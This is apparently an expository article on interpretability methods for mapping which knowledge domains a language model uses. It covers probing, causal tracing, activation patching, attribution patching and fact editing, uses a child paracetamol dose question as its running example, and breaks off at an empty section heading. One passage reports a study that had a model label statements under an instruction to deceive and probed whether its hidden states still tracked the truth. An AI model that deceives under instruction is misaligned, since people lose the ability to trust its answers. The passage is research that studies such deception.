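# Mapping which domains of knowledge a language model uses on a given input

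## What it means for a model to use a domain of knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Trained on a very large body of writing, it learns about medicine, law, arithmetic, grammar and social life, and stores this knowledge in a single set of unlabeled numerical parameters. Researchers who study the insides of these models want to know which domains of knowledge a model uses to answer a particular question. A domain is any category of knowledge or skill the researcher chooses, such as an academic subject, a kind of reasoning or a language. A domain map assigns domains to parts of the network, or to directions in its internal activity, and researchers can use it to identify which domains an input engages.

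A map of the domains a model uses on an input would let an auditor check whether a clinical answer relies on medical knowledge or on incidental wording. It would also show a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge which parts of the model to target, and it might help in choosing which of several models should receive a query.

Suppose a model is asked how many milligrams of paracetamol a 20 kg child should get in one dose. By a common rule of 15 mg per kilogram, the answer is 300. A person needs one medical fact and one multiplication to work this out, and we might expect a model to need both too. Tests of medical calculation give this some support. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of such problems, distinguishes errors in the medical rule, in the values taken from the patient's note, and in the arithmetic. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of that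 benchmark, reports that when the prompt supplies the formulas, errors of recall almost disappear, while wrong values and imprecise arithmetic remain. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) instead removed the arithmetic by training models to write a short program for an interpreter to run. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the extra training.

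The two ingredients can be separated in behaviour, but that does not settle what happens inside a model on a particular input. The training text may have contained a dosing table with a row for 20 kg, in which case the model could produce 300 without multiplying. A domain map describes the knowledge the model uses, which may differ from what a person would need to answer the same question.

### The parts of a transformer

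Nearly all current language models are transformers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do in their survey, a layer turns a hidden state *h* into a new one in two steps:

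*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Both steps add to what was already there, so a running total passes from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this total the residual stream.

In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current token. Only attention heads move information between tokens. In the dose question, the model predicts the answer from the last token, so some heads must move whatever it needs from "paracetamol" and "20" to that token.

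The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. Neuron *j* compares the hidden state *h*′ with its own input vector *k*ⱼ to compute an activation *s*ⱼ = σ(*h*′ · *k*ⱼ), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. It then adds *s*ⱼ times an output vector *v*ⱼ to the residual stream. Newer models add a gate to this calculation, but the idea is the same. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, count 458,752 such neurons in Mistral-7B, a model of modest size.

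After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. When researchers interfere with a model, they usually measure the effect as a change in the probability of the right answer or in the gap between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

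### Decodable, selective, causally used

The statement that a model "used medicine" on the dose question could mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Using a domain could mean that the domain is decodable from the model's hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states from medical and other questions, trains a separate classifier (a probe) to tell them apart, and applies it to the hidden states of the dose question. The probe would very likely return "medicine", if only because the question contains the word "paracetamol". In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate pairs of drug classes, such as adrenergic alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists, using the tokens that name the class. With the vectors of those tokens added together, the probe reached its best performance before the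 first layer. They conclude that the meaning is present in the input vectors. But the two names contain different tokens, so a classifier could also tell them apart without any pharmacology.

Using medical knowledge could also mean that some of the model's components are selective for medicine. Armstrong and colleagues measure a neuron's selectivity by averaging the size of its activation over the inputs of each domain, then dividing each average by the sum of the averages to get the neuron's share for that domain. With four domains, a neuron that responds equally to all of them has a share of 0.25 for each, and they count a neuron as strongly selective if its share for one domain is above 0.60. Other researchers call a component selective if it matters more to one domain than to the rest. Establishing this requires intervening on the component or estimating the effect of an intervention.

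People usually mean that the answer causally depends on those components. To test this, researchers change a component, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the output with the original. They may ablate the component, which means setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, or they may use activation patching, which copies in an activation from a different run. Causal tracing, the best-known method of this family, damages the input first. Khwaja and colleagues used patching as well as probing. They asked a model which of two compounds is a vasoconstrictor, changed the drug class so that the other compound became correct, and copied activations from the original run into the changed one. Patching the drug-class tokens in roughly the first ten layers moved the answer a long way back toward the original. This is evidence that the answer depends on those activations,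 and probing alone had not provided evidence of this. Because both prompts were medical, the experiment shows that the answer depends on which drug class the model is processing, but it can't show whether the answer depends on anything the two runs share, including "medicine".

### Where the claims come apart

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out the weakness of decodability as evidence of use. The probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe may pick up a correlation that plays no part in the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses.

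Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode information that their task does not require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors, since accuracy was only 60 to 63 percent when the networks started from random ones. The networks were small and of a kind older than the transformer. The design guarantees that tense was useless for the task, which is slightly weaker than showing that the networks' outputs never responded to it.

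In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct label factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. An existing probe could detect from the model's hidden states whether a statement was true. They broke the hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 percent for random ones. On statements held out from the ranking, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 12.2 versus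 8.5 percent. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had only a small effect on the model's answers.

Selectivity can mislead in the same way. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested neurons that an earlier method, LAPE, picks out because they tend to be active in one language. Silencing the "Chinese" neurons of LLaMA2-7B lowered its score on a Chinese exam from 0.347 to 0.341. Silencing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 0.317, so the "Chinese" neurons mattered less than random ones. Silencing the "Vietnamese" neurons slightly raised the Vietnamese score. Scores had little room to fall, because the model started not far above guessing on these four-option multiple-choice exams. The test could still register damage, since silencing neurons that Le and Li chose for their estimated contribution to the output lowered the Vietnamese score from 0.372 to 0.223.

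A probe can also fail to recover information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that patching some middle-layer states in transformers that count objects in images changes the prediction, although a probe recovers little about the count from those states.

An ablation that does no harm doesn't show that a domain is unused, because the network may hold another copy of the same information (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). Suppose a network stores the same quantity *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy, and perhaps the rest of the network can too. In small models that tracked parity or nested brackets, Jiang found that a refitted probe recovered its accuracy after such a deletion in every case checked. When Jiang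 kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance, most of the task turned out to depend on representations that had looked unused.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model left the relevant information unused. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models stories in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer supported by the story about 97 percent of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right on roughly half the items. The direction the probe read did take part in one model's computation on ordinary commonsense questions, since deleting it removed 96 percent of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and for its reversed version. However, pushing along that direction would not flip the answer.

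### The kinds of domain

All of this requires a list of domains, which studies draw up in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues use one list of academic subjects, sorted by the exam that a question comes from, and another of languages and code. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use kinds of reasoning borrowed from research on networks in the human brain. They define each kind through minimal pairs, each made of two inputs that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. A pair for formal reasoning is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In a pair for social reasoning, a colleague either takes credit for someone's work or helps with a flat tyre, and the expected emotion is anger in the first case and gratitude in the second. Khwaja and colleagues take a narrower approach and use types of factual relation, such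 as the one between a compound and its drug class.

The dose question lands somewhere different under each.

| Way of sorting | Categories | Place of the dose question |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subject | Quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, elementary science | Biomedical or quantitative, depending on the exam that contains it |
| Kind of reasoning | Language, formal, physical, social | Formal, for the multiplication; the medical fact has no obvious place |
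| Language or code | English, Spanish, Chinese, code | English |
| Factual relation | Compound to drug class, disease to symptom, and so on | Drug to dose; the multiplication has no obvious place |

Each of these labels is correct for a different question, and an input's label need not match the components on which its answer depends. Armstrong and colleagues gave three models school mathematics problems worded in English. Silencing the neurons most selective for computer code lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random ones. Silencing the English-selective neurons made little difference in two of the models and lowered accuracy by 13 points in the third. Judged by the effects of silencing, these problems are closer to code than to English, even though they are written in English. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, since the models solved only 31 to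 41 percent of the problems before any silencing and one of them did better after random silencing, which the researchers attributed to sampling noise. Still, the multiplication in the dose question might well appear as "code" on a map made by silencing neurons.

A researcher's categories also need not match any sharp division inside the model. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) reports that hidden states for mathematical and biomedical questions overlap, which is a problem for an example on the border between the two. Within medicine, *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) found that drugs cluster more by medical specialty than by mechanism of action in most of the models it examined. In Llama3.3-70B, the separation scores were 0.19 for specialty and 0.07 for mechanism, with wide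 margins of error, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation.

### Two senses of stability

A map is of limited use if it holds only for the prompt and model it was made from. It should be stable across prompts that require the same knowledge, such as when somebody rewords the dose question or moves the child's weight to the end of the sentence. If the weight is now in pounds, the question also requires a conversion, and a map that stayed exactly the same would be suspect.

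Stability across models is harder even to define, because a neuron in one model has no counterpart in another. Comparisons have to use something coarser, such as the depth at which a kind of knowledge seems to sit, or which tasks share neurons. Marinescu and colleagues compared depth for several medical topics, including drug dosage, which is similar to the dose example. Most medical knowledge appeared in the first half of the layers in Llama3.3-70B, and in the second half in GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B. For dosage, the results were inconclusive even within a single model. In Llama3.3-70B, two methods pointed to the first half of the network but disagreed about which layers. In Qwen-32B, the best patching score was 7.3 with a spread of 12.3, where 1 means that patching fully restores the answer.

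## How causal tracing works and what it shows

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts. They used prompts that contain a subject and a relation but omit the object. For example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They then ran the model on each prompt in three ways.

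### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher records the hidden state of every token after every layer.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The other words stay intact, so the model still has the information that the prompt asks for a place. But it has lost much of the information about which landmark is meant, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.

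The third run starts with the same noise. At one token and one layer, the researcher overwrites the hidden state with its value from the clean run, then lets the remaining layers compute without further interference. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the restored state carried information about the subject that helps to produce the answer. Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)

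indirect effect = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

Suppose a model assigns the answer 300 a probability of 0.90 on the dose question, and noise on the word "paracetamol" lowers this to 0.10. Restoring the hidden state of "paracetamol" after layer 12 raises the probability to 0.55. The indirect effect of that state is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so restoring the state recovers 56 percent of the loss. Many later studies report this fraction because it allows comparison between models that start from different probabilities.

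For a complete trace, the researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. A 12-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 576 restored runs, and Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten samples of noise. The result is a grid with one number for each token and layer. The numbers aren't labeled by domain, such as medicine or arithmetic, so linking them to domains takes further steps.

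The grid also depends on which part of the prompt the noise corrupted. In the dose example, the answer depends on the child's weight, but a state that carries only the weight would have an indirect effect of zero, because the noise left the weight intact and the state is the same in all three runs. To trace the weight, the researcher would have to add the noise to "20".

### What the traces showed in GPT-2 XL

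The main results come from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.5 percent in the corrupted runs, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a state had a large effect at two sites. The late site was at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers. This is unsurprising, since the model reads its prediction from there, and restoring the very last state has to restore the whole prediction. The early site was at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers, and they had not expected it. The average indirect effect peaked there at 8.7 points, at layer 15, which is almost half of the total. (Their appendix puts the restored probability at this place at 15.0 percent, which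 would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

A restored hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so a peak at layer 15 isn't enough to identify which component supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of the MLPs and of the attention steps separately. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the early site, restoring the MLP outputs had an effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

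They also restored a hidden state while freezing the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but higher states kept most of theirs. This is what one would expect if the low states identify the subject and the middle MLPs add what the model has learned about it. Freezing attention produced no such change. From these results, they proposed that middle MLPs recall properties of a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

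The same pattern appeared with other kinds of noise, though the effects were smaller. When the noise was much weaker than the standard setting, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to trace anything. Two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, gave similar traces, but attention in the first layers played a larger role.

### Later models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs again had the largest effects at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the early attention outputs also had a large effect. DeepSeek models built on LLaMA showed results similar to those of the LLaMA models.

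Choe and colleagues conclude that early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do in Qwen-based models, but the evidence for this ranking is mixed. In one experiment on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they restored a state but blocked particular components by holding them at their corrupted values. Blocking the attention layers with the most concentrated effects lowered the average indirect effect by 8 percent, while blocking the corresponding MLP layers lowered it by 84 percent. They attribute the small drop for attention to information taking other paths around the blocked layers. In a further test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, and doing this to early attention caused considerable harm in most Qwen models. But they measured harm by counting how many of the model's fifty most likely next tokens resembled words in Wikipedia passages about the subject, which doesn't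 directly show whether the model gives the right answer. It seems safer to say that early attention matters in Qwen in addition to the MLPs.

In June 2026, Park and Jo's *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* extended causal tracing to masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps. Each position can draw on the text both before and after it. Park and Jo compared two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with two ordinary models of matching size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They placed eight blanks after each prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first blank.

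All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mostly due to MLPs in the early-to-middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, mostly due to attention. Early attention also made a smaller contribution in Qwen and Dream, consistent with what Choe and colleagues saw in Qwen. LLaDA's early site is stronger evidence than the agreement between Qwen and Dream, because LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights.

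The early peaks were lower in the diffusion models. For the third of facts on which each model was most confident, restoring the best layer recovered on average 86 percent of the loss in LLaMA and 77 percent in Qwen, but 53 percent in Dream and 31 percent in LLaDA. Confidence can't fully explain the difference, because when Park and Jo compared facts to which the paired models gave similar probabilities, LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57 percent as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 percent as high as Qwen's. They infer that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

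The early site is therefore fairly general for short factual prompts with one-word answers. The largest model in these three studies has 20 billion parameters, and none of the studies traced a question that requires both a fact and a calculation.

### Patching from a minimal pair

Adding noise puts the network into states that ordinary text may never produce. Activation patching avoids this by using a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one detail. For the dose question, the second prompt might describe a child of 30 kg instead of 20 kg, which changes the answer from 300 to 450. The researcher copies an activation from the 20 kg run into the 30 kg run and measures how far the output moves from 450 toward 300. Because the prompts differ only in the child's weight, any effect must come from information about that weight. The method cannot detect the role of anything the prompts share,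 as in the drug-class experiment of Khwaja and colleagues.

The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a clean state into a damaged or altered run, as causal tracing does, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, given what is still intact in that run. Copying an altered state into the clean run, like ablation, tests whether the original state is necessary for the answer.

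The two tests can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose two attention heads each carry the child's weight to the last token, and one copy is enough. Restoring either head recovers the answer, so each is sufficient. Removing either from the clean run has no effect because the other still carries the weight, so neither is necessary. Now suppose one head carries the weight and the other carries the drug, and the corruption has damaged both. Restoring one head alone helps little, but removing either from the clean run loses the answer. Redundant heads, as in the first case, would fit the large effect of restoring early attention in Qwen and the small effect of blocking it.

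### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Patching every MLP neuron of Mistral-7B at a single token would take hundreds of thousands of runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that also supplies gradients during training. For a component whose activation is *a* in the run under study and *a*′ in the other run, the estimate is

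effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

where *m* is the measure of the output, such as the gap between the logits for 300 and 450. The gradient ∂*m*/∂*a* is the rate at which *m* changes when *a* changes slightly. Multiplying it by the whole difference assumes that the rate stays the same all the way from *a* to *a*′, which would be true if the rest of the network were linear.

*m* is not a linear function of *a*, so the error in attribution patching can be large. Suppose a later neuron responds only when *a* exceeds 1, so that *m* = max(0, *a* − 1), and the two activations are *a* = 0 and *a*′ = 3. Exact patching changes *m* from 0 to 2. The gradient at *a* = 0 is 0, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0. A common fix is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. In this example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for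 the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the change in activation, 3, gives the correct effect of 2.

The approximation may be good enough for coarse questions. Park and Jo also scored the MLP layers of LLaDA and Dream by activation times gradient, which is attribution patching with *a*′ set to zero. The resulting layer rankings correlated with those from causal tracing at 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. When they set the MLP outputs to zero and measured the damage directly, the correlations with tracing were 0.95 and 0.98. So three methods with different weaknesses identified much the same depth, although agreement on layers is a less demanding test than agreement on single neurons.

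### Why zeroing can mislead

To ablate a component, the researcher replaces its output with another value and has to choose that value. Zero is a natural choice but often a poor one. Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to some later quantity on ordinary questions and 5.2 on medical ones, and later layers have learned to work with a value of around 5. Setting the neuron to zero on a medical question shifts the quantity by 5.2 and may ruin the answer, so the neuron would seem vital to medicine. Replacing its output with its value on an ordinary question shifts the quantity by only 0.2, which is the part of the neuron's contribution specific to medicine.

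Replacing the component's output with its average over many inputs removes most of this problem. But the average can still be a value that the component never takes, as when it is strongly active on half the inputs and inactive on the rest. A value taken from the other input in a minimal pair is one that the network does produce in normal operation. Each replacement compares the component's output with a different alternative, so an effect size from an ablation means little unless the reader knows which replacement the researcher used.

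### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods of this sort on common tasks. One half of it concerns circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Each method scores the connections in a model. The evaluators keep the highest-scoring ones, from 0.1 percent up to 50 percent of the total, and set everything else to its value on a paired prompt. They measure how much of the model's behaviour is left with

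faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing kept)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing kept))

where *m* is the gap between the logits of the original prompt's answer and the paired prompt's answer. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Averaging over circuit sizes gives one score, which can exceed 1 because a circuit may omit components that work against the right answer.

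Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn by training which connections to keep did best on circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported scores from a later competition on the same benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, but they included scores for exact patching of connections in only three settings. Two use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". In the third, the model reads an object's colour from the prompt and picks the matching letter.

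| Method (higher scores are better) | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching, values from a paired prompt | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Attribution with integrated gradients (on the inputs) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Combination of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

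Plain attribution patching does much worse than exact patching on the names task, and integrated gradients recover much of that loss, or more than all of it. The approximation beats exact patching in both Qwen columns. This can happen because exact patching measures each connection on its own, and the best single connections need not make the best circuit. The evaluation uses values from paired prompts, which probably favours methods that also use them, although average values did better than paired ones for Qwen on the names task.

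A second score in the competition measures the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is best. Random circuits in the four language models scored around 0.7. Attribution with integrated gradients scored 0.00 for Llama-3.1 8B on addition and subtraction, and 0.22 on the harder set of school science questions. The weaker science result matters more for domain maps, because those questions are the closest the benchmark comes to an academic subject. One competing team noticed that the same connection could help on some examples of a task and hurt on others. Filtering out such connections helped the team match or beat the strongest earlier methods in several settings, but its distance for Llama-3.1 on the multiple-choice task was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary integrated gradients.

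The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a hidden state, such as the country a city is in, so that changing the variable changes the model's answer as expected. Distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples, did best in the original comparison. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw coordinates of the hidden state.

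### A traced site need not be a storage site

Meng and colleagues tested their account of recall by editing facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output matrix *W* of one MLP as a memory in which a vector *k* for a subject retrieves a vector *v* encoding facts about that subject. ROME changes *W* so that *Wk* equals a new *v*, such as one that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, while disturbing other memories as little as possible. They edited the middle layers because tracing had pointed to them, and the edits worked very well. This success suggested, but did not prove, that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

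In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this holds fact by fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong trace at that layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Many of these had their strongest traces outside the layers that people usually edit. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs around each layer and measured the fraction of the lost probability that this recovered. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest increase possible. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

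The correlation between trace and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit scores, and adding the traces raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME alone may not be a fair test of the traces, because its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tried except the last, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained less of the variance, 58.5 percent on average, which left more for the traces to explain, but they still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They added the most, about 3 points, when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which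 is nearly the same situation as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They think it shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights will alter the output. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change at one layer can override the contributions of other layers, wherever the fact was originally. This explanation seems right to methodologically careful readers of either result, but it has a drawback.

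A successful edit is then no longer evidence that the trace found the right place, and a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge can't rely on a trace to choose which weights to edit.

Later results fit this view. When Park and Jo compared whole layers instead of single facts, the layers with the strongest traces in LLaDA were also the best to edit (correlation 0.98). In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in higher layers where the traces had faded. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

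The objection matters less for the question of which knowledge an answer depends on, because that question concerns activations during a run, which tracing measures.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or may have guessed from her Swedish-looking name. Earlier studies selected prompts by whether the model answered correctly, so they could have averaged the two cases together.

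To separate them, Saynova and colleagues built four sets of prompts for each of three models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. For exact recall, they required a correct answer about a subject with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, no sign of a shortcut, and a prediction that stayed among the model's top three in at least five rewordings. For shortcuts, they used invented names, which the model cannot have learned anything about. GPT-2 XL, for example, assigns Japanese citizenship to "Hirashima Hideyoshi". They counted a prediction as a guess if it was about an obscure subject and appeared under only one wording of the prompt. The fourth set was ordinary text in which the next word is not a fact.

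Only exact recall produced the clear peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token. No position stood out when the model used shortcuts, and the late layers at the last token mattered most for guesses and ordinary text. This supports Meng and colleagues' account of recall, but limits it to cases where the model recalls a fact.

They then traced a mixture of 330 recalled facts, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The average showed the familiar peak in the middle MLPs, although 67 percent of the sample was shortcuts or guesses. For example, if restoring a state recovers 60 percent of the loss for a third of the prompts and 5 percent for the others, the average is about 23 percent, and the peak remains in the same place. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly attribute the peak to all the prompts. Single traces do vary more than their average.

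How far this affects the original results is unclear. Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 of the 1,209 known facts behind the GPT-2 XL traces as possible shortcuts and classed 478 as likely recall. Their filters detect only that a shortcut was available, and the researchers acknowledge that reproducing the pattern with a mixture does not prove that the original sample was a mixture. They could not check for guesses because the dataset has only one wording for each fact.

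They also trained a small classifier to identify which of the four sets a single prompt came from, based on its trace. It was right 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A trace may therefore carry some information about how the model reached a particular answer. But the sets also differ in how well known their subjects are and how probable the predictions were, and the classifier may have relied on those differences instead.

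## From a causal trace to a domain map

A causal trace gives a number for each token and layer, or, at finer resolution, for each neuron. To turn these numbers into a domain map, researchers repeat the measurement on many inputs already sorted by domain, then look for components that matter more to one domain than to the others. Han and colleagues did this with 46 tasks. The method has six steps, each relying on an assumption that can fail. Researchers choose the domains, build tasks for them, score every component, keep the highest-scoring ones, compare the resulting sets, and test the sets by removing them from the model.

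### From domains to sets of components

When we choose the domains, we assume that the list covers the knowledge the model uses. If the list contains only medicine, arithmetic and law, the map will still show a question that depends on knowing the size of a pound as some mixture of those three.

The researcher then builds tasks to represent each domain, using minimal pairs where possible. For medicine, the pair might replace paracetamol with ibuprofen in the dose question, which changes the answer from 300 to 200 if ibuprofen is dosed by a common rule of 10 mg per kilogram. For arithmetic, the researcher could reuse the pair that changes the child's weight from 20 kg to 30 kg. This method assumes that each change isolates one domain, but here changing the drug also changes the multiplication. A neuron that helps to multiply 15 by 20 will probably also respond when the 15 becomes a 10, so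 it would be included in the medical set too.

The researcher scores the components with ablation, activation patching or attribution patching and averages the results over many pairs. This assumes that the average describes the individual pairs, which it didn't for the mixture of facts, shortcuts and guesses that Saynova and colleagues traced. Scoring components one at a time also assumes that they don't compensate for each other. If two heads are redundant, each can get a score of zero when it is ablated alone.

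Keeping only the top 0.1 percent of components, for example, assumes that a few components account for most of the effect. If the scores decline smoothly, the map will leave out neurons that are almost as important as some it includes.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, followed most of these steps for 14 kinds of knowledge, such as the language of a country or the colour of the inside of a fruit. Working with GPT-2 Medium, they went through the connections between components one by one, set each to zero, and computed

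*S*(*e*) = log *P*(answer, with connection *e*) − log *P*(answer, without connection *e*)

Each circuit kept only the connections for which *S*(*e*) reached a threshold. The circuits had between 92 and 573 connections, less than a tenth of the network. On the facts used to build them, the circuits alone ranked the right answer among the ten most probable tokens 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the full model. On other facts of the same kinds, the circuits reached 47 percent and the full model 44 percent.

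Results for individual circuits varied widely around these averages. On the other facts, the circuit for country languages scored 75 percent, compared with 16 for the full model, while the circuit for fruit colours scored 13 percent, compared with 93 for the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on everything, but this is a weak comparison, since a network that has lost most of its connections at random probably can't do any task. The tests show how far each circuit is sufficient for its own kind of knowledge. To find out whether the circuit for country languages also matters for capital cities, a researcher has to compare the circuits with each other.

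### Measuring overlap

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 neurons, and a researcher keeps the top 1,000 for medicine and the top 1,000 for arithmetic. If 230 neurons are in both sets, the two sets together contain 1,000 + 1,000 − 230 = 1,770 different neurons. The overlap is

230 / 1,770 ≈ 0.13

The observed overlap is about 260 times what we would expect by chance. If the sets were random, each medical neuron would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being in the arithmetic set, so we would expect one shared neuron and an overlap of 1/1,999, or about 0.0005.

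Chance isn't a very informative baseline, though, because some neurons probably help with almost any question. The method's consistency within one domain is a more useful one. The researcher could split the medical pairs into two halves and find the top 1,000 neurons for each. If the two sets share 600 neurons, their overlap is 600/1,400, or 0.43, and the overlap of 0.13 between medicine and arithmetic should be compared with 0.43 instead of 1. A third domain with the same question format provides another baseline. If medicine and law share 200 neurons, their overlap is 0.11, so medicine and arithmetic have little more in common than any two kinds of exam question.

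The overlap also depends on the size of the sets. With 10,000 neurons in each, random sets would share about 100, and the chance level would rise tenfold to 0.005. A difference in size also limits the overlap. The smallest and largest circuits of Yao and colleagues have 92 and 573 connections, so their overlap could not exceed 92/573, or 0.16, even if the larger contained all of the smaller. Overlaps from studies with different cut-offs are therefore hard to compare.

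If we interpret overlap as shared knowledge, we assume that a shared neuron has the same function in both domains. Measuring the overlap doesn't test this assumption. The measure is also symmetric, so we can't use it to tell whether medicine depends on arithmetic more than the other way around.

### Reading a damage matrix

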